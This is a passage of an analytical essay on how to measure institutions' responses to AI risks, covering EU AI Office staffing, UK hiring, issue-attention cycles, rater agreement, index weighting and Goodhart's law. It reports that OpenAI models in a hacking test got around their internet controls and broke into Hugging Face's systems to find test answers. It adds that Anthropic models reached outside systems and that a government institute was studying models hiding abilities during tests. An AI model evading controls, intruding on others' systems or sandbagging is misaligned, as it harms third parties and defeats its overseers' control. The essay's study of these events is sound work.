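The gaps depend heavily on which texts they are measured from. In March 2022, researchers at a drug-discovery company reported that their software had proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Measuring from that paper, which concerned chemical weapons, would raise the lag to OpenAI's Preparedness team from 4 months to 19. For AI that improves AI, a more recent starting point is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems take over AI research. The advert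 came 13 months later.

Even with the earlier starting point, institutions responded to biological weapons much faster than to superhuman AI. Governments already employed people to prevent biological attacks, so in Ocasio's terms the issue had channels to decision-makers before chatbots existed. Companies could also test a model's biological knowledge in 2023, while nobody had a superhuman system to test. Timing probably mattered too, because frontier companies were far richer in 2023 than in 2014. Three chains are too few to separate these explanations.

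OpenAI's advert also changed after it first appeared. The OECD entry gives a maximum salary of $445,000, while OpenAI's later version, titled *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, offers up to $500,000. The later version also includes ways to verify that companies are obeying future safety agreements, and oversight that would still work on superhuman models. OpenAI may have added some of these problems after the first advert, so the first advert's date may be too early for the company's commitment to them.

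### Staff promised and staff hired in Brussels

The EU's staffing figures show how much announcing a commitment can differ from carrying it out. The European Commission established the AI Office on 24 January 2024, according to the OECD. That May it promised the office 140 staff, some 80 of whom still had to be recruited, Euronews (2024) reported. The other 60 already worked for the Commission. Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) nevertheless stated that the office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June. A researcher relying on that article would conclude that the Commission had met its commitment within 18 days.

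The Commission hoped to fill the 80 posts by the end of 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Why work at the EU AI Office?* (2024). A year after the promise, the office had 100 staff, so it had filled about half the posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that by around September 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. The next available figure, from mid-2026, is more than 140. The office therefore met its original target between 15 months and about two years after announcing it, but probably missed its later target of about 160.

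Two senior posts at the European Commission's AI Office took longer to fill than most. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (June 2024) reported that the office had neither a chief scientific adviser nor a head of its AI safety unit, and didn't expect to announce them before the summer. The safety unit got its head 18 months later, according to Bertuzzi's *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (2025).

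MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser* reported that the Commission first looked among its own staff for someone to fill the AI Office post. Petropoulos and Reddel's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* argued that an internal official with the right scientific credentials would be very hard to find, and that a weak appointment would make it harder to recruit other experts. Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* reported that the Commission advertised the post in November and December 2024 and received dozens of applications, but was still looking in May 2025. By late July 2026, about 20 months after the advert appeared and just before the office gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models, the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Italian professor at Oxford who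 works on the verification and control of automated systems. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes his job as supporting the scientific assessment of those models, work the office had spent two years preparing for without a lead scientific adviser.

### Why the 2026 figures differ

Seven figures for the EU office circulated in 2026, and most of them are compatible because they count different groups.

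According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit. The office's own web page, *European AI Office* (European Commission), still gave "more than 125" after May 2026. That is consistent with 140, but somebody had probably updated the page without changing the number. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only the unit that evaluates models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* combined that unit with the one for regulation and compliance.

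| When | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| After May 2026 | More than 125 | The whole office, probably from 2025 |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | The whole office |
| 28 July | 36 | The unit that evaluates models |
| Late July | 71 | Both enforcement units |
| July | About 40 | Contract posts expected in 2027 |
| 31 July | 38 | Additional people for the office |
| September | About 40 | The safety unit |

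If Stan's 36 people are the safety unit, the regulation and compliance unit has 35. The difference between 36 and Virkkunen's "over 40" could come from departures, or the higher figure could include trainees or staff on loan from national governments. Fortune (2026) described an additional 38 people as part of a current expansion. These are probably the planned contract staff, with a slightly different estimate of their number. If so, they had not started work in July.

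The July figure of "about 40" counted new Commission posts for 2027, while the September figure of "about 40" counted people already in the safety unit. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites the New York Times for the September figure. A reader who confused the two could think the Commission had filled its 2027 posts before 2027 began.

Neither total should include the office's 60 outside experts, who advise it while keeping their jobs elsewhere. The European Commission announced their appointment to a scientific panel for two-year terms in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

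### Why Britain hired faster

The UK institute had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. If it started with almost nobody in mid-2023, it grew by nearly ten people a month. The EU office grew from 60 to 125 between May 2024 and September 2025, or about four a month. The difference is larger for work on advanced AI, because the EU office also has units for robotics, innovation and health. Its two enforcement units had 71 people in July 2026, less than a third of the UK institute's total a year earlier.

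Funding partly explains this. The UK's AI Security Institute began with £100 million (about $135 million) and now reports funding of £66 million a year, while the EU office had €46.5 million (about $55 million). A larger budget pays for more posts, but the Commission had already approved the EU's posts for an adviser and a head of safety, so budget size can't explain why they stayed empty.

Recent EU adverts that Transformer examined offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes. The UK institute's top package is £145,000 (roughly $195,000), though its lower bands overlap with the EU's. Pay is therefore a plausible reason for the EU's difficulty in hiring senior engineers, whom frontier companies pay far more than either government does. It is a weaker explanation for why the Commission took 18 months to find a head for its safety unit. Delescluse had spent two decades in digital policy,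 so it seems unlikely that competition from OpenAI to hire him caused the delay.

Nationality rules reduce the number of candidates. The EU's July call is open only to citizens of member states, who must also know two EU languages. The UK institute can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical jobs. The Commission can make exceptions, but the American it chose as its chief competition economist in 2023 withdrew after criticism from politicians including President Macron. The Commission said it would prefer a European as the scientific adviser. The Commission's panel of outside experts is less restricted by nationality and includes Miles Brundage, the American who once advised OpenAI on AGI readiness.

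Slow procedure is probably the best explanation for the long vacancies. Transformer quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, as saying that some candidates took other jobs while waiting for the EU office to decide. The UK institute's founders freed it from much of the usual civil service process. A rule that adds three months to every appointment does more damage in AI than in most fields, because good candidates have other offers. Low pay and a small pool of eligible people make delays worse, since losing a single candidate to a slow decision may mean starting the search again.

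At least two experts left the EU office for the UK institute in 2025, while Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way, to the EU's safety unit. The EU has legal powers over companies that the UK institute lacks, and some specialists evidently value that more than a higher salary.

### Fading attention and institutional friction

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem tends to rise and fall, using environmental pollution as his main example. Experts know about the problem before the public does. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that somebody can fix it. As people gradually realise how expensive a solution would be and who would have to pay, they become discouraged or bored, and their attention moves elsewhere. Downs called this the "issue-attention cycle". He thought it had lasting effects, because agencies and programmes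 created during the alarm usually survive it, and interest in the problem can revive from time to time.

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones studied why institutions stay the same for long periods and then change abruptly. People who benefit from existing policy defend it, and new policy needs the agreement of many separate decision-makers. Jones and colleagues called this resistance institutional friction and used it to explain why budgets change less often than news coverage. Pressure for change builds until it overcomes the friction, often because someone has presented the issue in a new way or taken it to a different institution, and the resulting change can be very large.

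Together, the two accounts imply that a delay can become a permanent loss. Suppose discussion of a risk creates pressure for one extra safety post a month. A low-friction institution hires one person every month, while a high-friction institution waits until there is pressure for twelve posts and fills them all at once. After three years each has hired 36 people, but the second has filled its posts an average of five and a half months late. If instead the pressure disappears after ten months because the public loses interest, the first institution has ten new staff and the second has none.

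Government bodies fit Downs's prediction that institutions outlast the alarm that created them fairly well. Britain created its institute in 2023, during the alarm that followed ChatGPT, and the institute continued after its name changed in 2025. The EU office kept growing. Company teams fit the prediction less well, since OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. A law or a public budget usually protects an agency when attention fades, while a company's executives can withdraw their support for a team at any time.

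A second wave of alarm began in the summer of 2026. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, describes how dozens of politicians called for new safety rules after a researcher left Anthropic over fears about out-of-control AI. According to Uuk, EU leaders had still not decided by late September whether to regulate more strictly, because of the economic cost if other countries didn't follow. This resembles the stage in Downs's account when people discover what a solution would cost. But three months is too short to tell whether interest is fading. The planned EU posts will be a better test in 2027, because they had no funding when the Commission advertised them. Downs would expect plans that are already funded to survive a loss of interest.

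Friction is more visible in the EU's staffing decisions than in its headcount. The EU made one decision in 2024 to add 80 posts and a plan in 2026 to add about 40. Recruitment spreads each increase over a year or more, so the totals of 60, 100, 125 and 140 look like steady growth. Testing Baumgartner and Jones's theory therefore requires the dates and sizes of the decisions. They tested it on thousands of budget changes, whereas two staffing plans can be consistent with it but can't confirm it.

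Gaps in the law, as well as staff shortages, can slow an institution down. Uuk also notes that the attack on Hugging Face fell into a legally unclear area, because the EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Doubling the safety unit's staff would not have removed the exemption, and amending the Act would probably take longer than hiring.

### When institutions move first

Institutions sometimes act before the public discusses a danger because they know more about it. Anthropic reported in July 2023 that it had spent the previous six months testing its models' biological knowledge with outside experts. That work began months before the MIT exercise became public, so Anthropic's lag for biological weapons was negative. OpenAI's advert on self-improving AI also came before Time's coverage. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how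 companies warn about self-improving AI while working to build it, mostly in secret. Their staff can see early results that outsiders can't, and the companies are also helping to create the danger they are hiring people to manage.

Governments can have the same advantage if companies give them early access to models. In *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the UK institute's director reported that it had built a test for early signs that AI systems can copy themselves, and was studying whether models hide their abilities during tests. An analyst who assumed that public discussion always comes first would have to record this work as a response to an earlier article or leave it out.

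A short lag doesn't prove that the discussion caused the commitment either. Four days after Time's August article, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announced a research programme with an $875,000 grant. A grant of that size takes more than four days to arrange, so the planning must have begun before the article appeared. The article and the programme may both have been responses to the same developments at the companies.

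Existing bodies can respond much faster than new ones. On 9 October 2026, about eleven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement. The office had taken about 20 months to find one adviser. A meeting is a much smaller commitment than a salaried post, but the comparison suggests that an institution's slowest step is often creating and filling a post.

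Closing a team can be faster still. Superalignment is an example that doesn't depend on Constantin's account of the disputed Preparedness closure. It appeared nine years after Bostrom's book and lasted ten months. Anyone who checked OpenAI's teams every June would have missed it, because OpenAI had not yet announced it in June 2023 and it was gone by June 2024.

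## How can the indicators be combined without counting the same event twice?

Because a safety team can open and close within a year, a researcher who wants to combine indicators has to collect them more often than that. She also has to make several choices before she starts, because they can decide the result. She could follow this procedure:

1. Write down the threat models, what counts as a safety workshop, advert or team, and how to treat borderline cases. If a new danger later needs its own category, reclassify all the old items too.
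2. Save job feeds every week, team pages and government careers pages every month, and workshop lists on the day the conference publishes them.
3. Record the totals on the same day, and state which total each share uses. The acceptance rate for workshops at NeurIPS (2026) was 21.4% of all 477 proposals but 22.5% of the valid ones.
4. Have two people classify every item without seeing each other's answers.
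5. Note when the institution made each decision, which may be well before the announcement, and any event it gave as a reason.
6. Publish the series for each indicator separately before calculating a combined score, and publish the weights with the score.

Someone who chose the categories in August 2026, after a summer of news about runaway AI agents, might have created one for such agents and found it growing fast.

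### Do two readers agree?

Suppose two people each read the same 200 adverts and decide whether each one concerns loss of control. The numbers are invented.

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 6 | 8 |
| First reader: no | 6 | 180 |

They agree on 186 adverts, or 93%. That sounds excellent, but most of the adverts obviously have nothing to do with loss of control, so two people answering at random would often agree as well. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that corrects for this. The first reader answered yes for 7% of the adverts and the second for 6%. If they had handed out those answers at random, both would have said yes 0.07 × 0.06 = 0.42% of the time and no 0.93 × 0.94 = 87.42% of the time, so they would have agreed on 87.84%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

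κ = (0.93 − 0.8784) / (1 − 0.8784) = 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The statisticians Landis and Koch called values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though they admitted that their divisions were arbitrary.

The readers' totals don't show how much they disagree. One found 14 adverts on loss of control and the other found 12, but only six adverts are on both lists. They should publish the kappa, then discuss the 14 adverts that only one of them listed. Such disagreements often arise because a rule is unclear, for example about where to put an AI agent that carries out a cyberattack by itself. They should clarify the rule and test it on fresh adverts, since they will remember the old ones.

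Kappa can be low for a rare category even when both readers are careful. It can also be 1 when both readers share the same misunderstanding, which is a risk when one language model is run twice, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

In the next example, which is also invented, a researcher has counted workshops at several conferences, job adverts from several companies, and the staff of those companies' safety teams. Each percentage is a share of its column's total.

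| Threat model | Workshops | Job adverts | Team staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 9 (45%) | 12 (15%) | 8 (16%) |
| Manipulation | 6 (30%) | 16 (20%) | 11 (22%) |
| Cyberattack | 4 (20%) | 24 (30%) | 14 (28%) |
| Weapons | 1 (5%) | 28 (35%) | 17 (34%) |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Adding up the raw counts would let adverts dominate because there are more of them, so the researcher combines the shares. She argues that company managers decide on both adverts and teams, while outside researchers propose the workshops, so she gives workshops half the weight and adverts and teams a quarter each. Loss of control scores 0.5 × 45 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.25 × 16, or about 30.3. A colleague thinks indicators that take more resources to produce should get more weight, and gives 10% to workshops, 30% to adverts and 60% to teams.

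| Threat model | Half for workshops | Weighted by cost | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 30.3 | 18.6 | 25.3 |
| Manipulation | 25.5 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| Cyberattack | 24.5 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Weapons | 19.8 | 31.4 | 24.7 |

The colleague's ranking is the reverse of the researcher's, though neither made a mistake. Even equal weights, which sound neutral, put cyberattack first, with all four dangers within two points of each other. The most interesting finding is that workshop organisers and companies emphasise opposite dangers, a contrast that is visible in the original table but lost in every combined score.

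The choice of denominator can also act as a hidden weight. Suppose the conferences accepted 100 workshops in all, and the companies advertised 800 jobs and employed 1,000 people. Loss of control then accounts for 9% of workshops, 1.5% of adverts and 0.8% of staff, while weapons account for 1%, 3.5% and 1.7%. An equal-weighted average of these shares puts loss of control first and weapons last, because the workshop shares are much larger and vary more than the others. If any defensible choice of weights would change the ranking, the researcher should publish the separate series without a ranking.

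### One attack and the changes that followed

Weighting the indicators cannot correct for a cause that several of them share. One incident can produce forum posts, a workshop, ten adverts and a reorganisation within months, raising all four series. If four equally noisy series have errors that correlate at 0.8 with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of about 1.2 independent series (4 / (1 + 3 × 0.8)).

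The attack on Hugging Face is a useful case because its dates are unusually well documented. OpenAI's models, during an internal test of their hacking ability, got around the controls on their internet access and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the solutions to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

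Several changes that look like responses began too early. Zamzmi and colleagues were due to settle the NeurIPS workshop list by 11 July, and Anthropic posted its advert for a cyber harm analyst on 10 July. The same day, Zeff (2026) reported the merger of OpenAI's safety and research teams in *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*. According to a company memo quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the merger was meant to give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. One team at OpenAI had noticed some of the models' unauthorised activity in late May, so the merger could conceivably be connected with that activity, but there is no evidence of a link.

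The American bill requiring a "kill switch" for powerful AI systems shows how an announcement can mislead. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release dated 23 July, presents the bill as addressing problems that the attack and another recent incident caused. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. The attack may have affected when the sponsors announced the bill and how much attention it got, but it can't explain why they drafted it.

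Other changes were clearly responses to the incident. OpenAI immediately stopped some research work, including runs in which its most advanced models could execute code, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The disclosure also led Anthropic to review its own tests, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. Anthropic examined more than 141,000 transcripts, found that its models had accessed the systems of three organisations, and suspended all cyber tests that could reach the public internet, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

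By September Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which its models had reached the internet. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that one outside partner had built all four tests. The four cases would add four to a count of incidents, but they are closer to a single finding about how Anthropic and its partner set up tests. Meta disclosed a case in August that also involved a mistake by an outside testing company. A researcher should find out whether it was the same company before treating Meta's case as independent evidence.

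OpenAI's new safeguards in August had at least two causes. The company had decided on 7 August that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Eight days later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the company's stronger safeguards as a response to the attack and, separately, to Astra. Some measures can be assigned to one cause. For example, OpenAI extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools only after the 7 August decision. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

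OpenAI also moved existing staff to security, safety and alignment. That may have been one of its largest commitments after the attack, but a count of job adverts could miss it, because moving staff doesn't require an advert.

The Preparedness team's reported closure came about a week after OpenAI's disclosure. TNW notes that the timing doesn't prove a connection, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. Yet the OECD entry on the reported closure classifies the closure as a new "hazard" and mentions the attack as background, so someone counting entries could count the attack twice.

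When an institution gives no reason for a change, other threat models can serve as a comparison. Suppose job adverts for work on cyberattacks rise from 20 to 32 in the six months after an attack, while those for work on weapons rise from 10 to 13. If cyberattack adverts had also grown by 30%, they would have reached 26, so the attack might explain about six of the extra twelve. This assumes that companies didn't pay for the new cyber jobs by cutting jobs on weapons, which would make the effect look too large.

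Once the researcher has linked items to an event, she should count them in the way that suits her question. Suppose an index rises from 8 items to 20, and nine of the twelve new ones are responses to a single attack. Counting those nine as one gives a total of 12, so the rise is 50% instead of 150%. The 50% figure is better for estimating how many separate pieces of evidence point to growing concern. If she wants to measure how strongly institutions responded, 150% is better, because each new team has to pay its own staff even if the same attack prompted all nine.

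### When repetition makes a danger more credible

A single event can keep producing new traces after the first news of it is old. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) starts from the finding that people judge a danger more likely when they can easily think of examples. Each public expression of concern makes examples easier to recall, so the concern seems more plausible and more people express it. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

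Two kinds of influence can combine to spread a belief about a danger. In an informational cascade, people who know little about the danger adopt the beliefs that others seem to hold. In a reputational cascade, they go along with the dominant view to win approval or avoid criticism, whatever they think privately. For example, a researcher might see that three companies are hiring people to work on runaway agents, assume they know something, and propose a workshop. A fourth company might then form a team to avoid looking careless. That makes five indicators, although perhaps only one of the first three companies had any evidence of its own.

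Some of this may have happened in the summer of 2026. On 6 August Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, said that continuing hacks by AI agents made passing the bill more urgent, according to an article on his website (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Four days later, another article on the site, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), described a wave of concern following disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Kuran and Sunstein call people who draw attention to particular cases to advance an agenda, whether selfish or altruistic, "availability entrepreneurs". A legislator who cites each new incident to support a bill fits that description, but may also be right about the danger.

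But the later disclosures added evidence that might have stayed hidden without the attention to OpenAI's attack. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure hadn't known about the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by starting debate on neglected problems, and that following others can be rational for someone with little information.

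A researcher can look for a cascade by recording whether each new item is based on a new observation or only cites earlier concern. Kuran and Sunstein expect people with a lot of private information to be harder to sway. An advert from an institute that has just tested a model is therefore probably better evidence of a danger than one from an employer that has only read the news.

### What happens when institutions know the score?

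In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. At about the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. A school that teaches only what is in the test raises its score but may give its pupils a worse education.

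If investors scored companies by their safety adverts, a company could split one advert for ten people into ten adverts, add "safety" to the titles of its security engineers and leave old adverts online. One person could do all that in an afternoon, and renaming a team would be nearly as easy. A more serious problem, based on Campbell's argument, is that a company might keep its safety staff in a separate team with an impressive name even though they would prevent more harm by working with the engineers who build the models.

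Counting costlier traces, such as salaries and computing power, helps because they are harder to fake, but a popular score also raises the reward for producing them. In the invented signalling example at the start, a safety team cost an indifferent company 12 units and earned it a reputation worth only 10. If investors' use of the score raised that reward to 15, a quarter of indifferent companies would form a team. Outsiders would then be only 80% sure that a company with a team was committed, so the reputation would be worth 80% of 15, or 12, which is exactly what the team costs.

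Indicators that cost companies more money are also harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring is its own estimate, and some of that spending protects the company's own systems. A company wanting a better score could relabel such spending as safety work without spending any more.

The researcher could deposit a sealed, dated copy of the scoring rules with a library or journal at the start of each year and publish it with the data at the end. This would make the rules harder to game during the year and still let others check the results afterwards, which permanent secrecy would prevent. Companies would learn the rules once they were published, so this works best if she changes which traces she samples each year but keeps the definitions fixed.

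### Does the index predict anything?

A researcher could test whether adverts are a valid indicator by checking if they predict the model evaluations or papers that an institution publishes the next year. For each institution and threat model, the researcher could compare its share of safety adverts in 2027 with its share of published evaluations in 2028. A simple correlation would overstate the adverts' predictive value. A company with a large biology team will probably advertise biology jobs and publish biological tests every year, so the adverts might add nothing to what its past publications already show.

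A fairer test compares a forecast that uses the adverts with a forecast of no change. Suppose biological tests make up 20% of a company's published evaluations in 2027 and 30% in 2028. The forecast of no change would be wrong by ten percentage points, while a forecast that also used the 2027 adverts and predicted 27% would be wrong by three. The adverts are useful if they reduce the error in most cases, including cases the researcher didn't use to build the forecast.

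Six institutions, five threat models and three pairs of years would give 90 comparisons, but far fewer would be independent, because only six institutions make the decisions and, within each, one danger's share can rise only if another's falls. For weapons, the safety reports that accompany new models would be a better outcome measure than conference papers, which include very little of that work.

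Researchers can also check an index against changes known from other sources. The EU AI Office more than doubled its staff between May 2024 and September 2025, so an index of its recruitment should have been high for much of that period. If it wasn't, the researcher probably missed adverts or the office recruited in some other way.

When adverts fail to predict publications, the next step is to check whether the company filled the posts. A company that hired five biologists and published nothing met its commitment but kept the results private, while one that never filled the posts may have dropped the plan. Repeating the tests every year would also help detect gaming. If adverts predicted hiring well until investors began to use the score, and badly afterwards, Goodhart's law would be a likely explanation.
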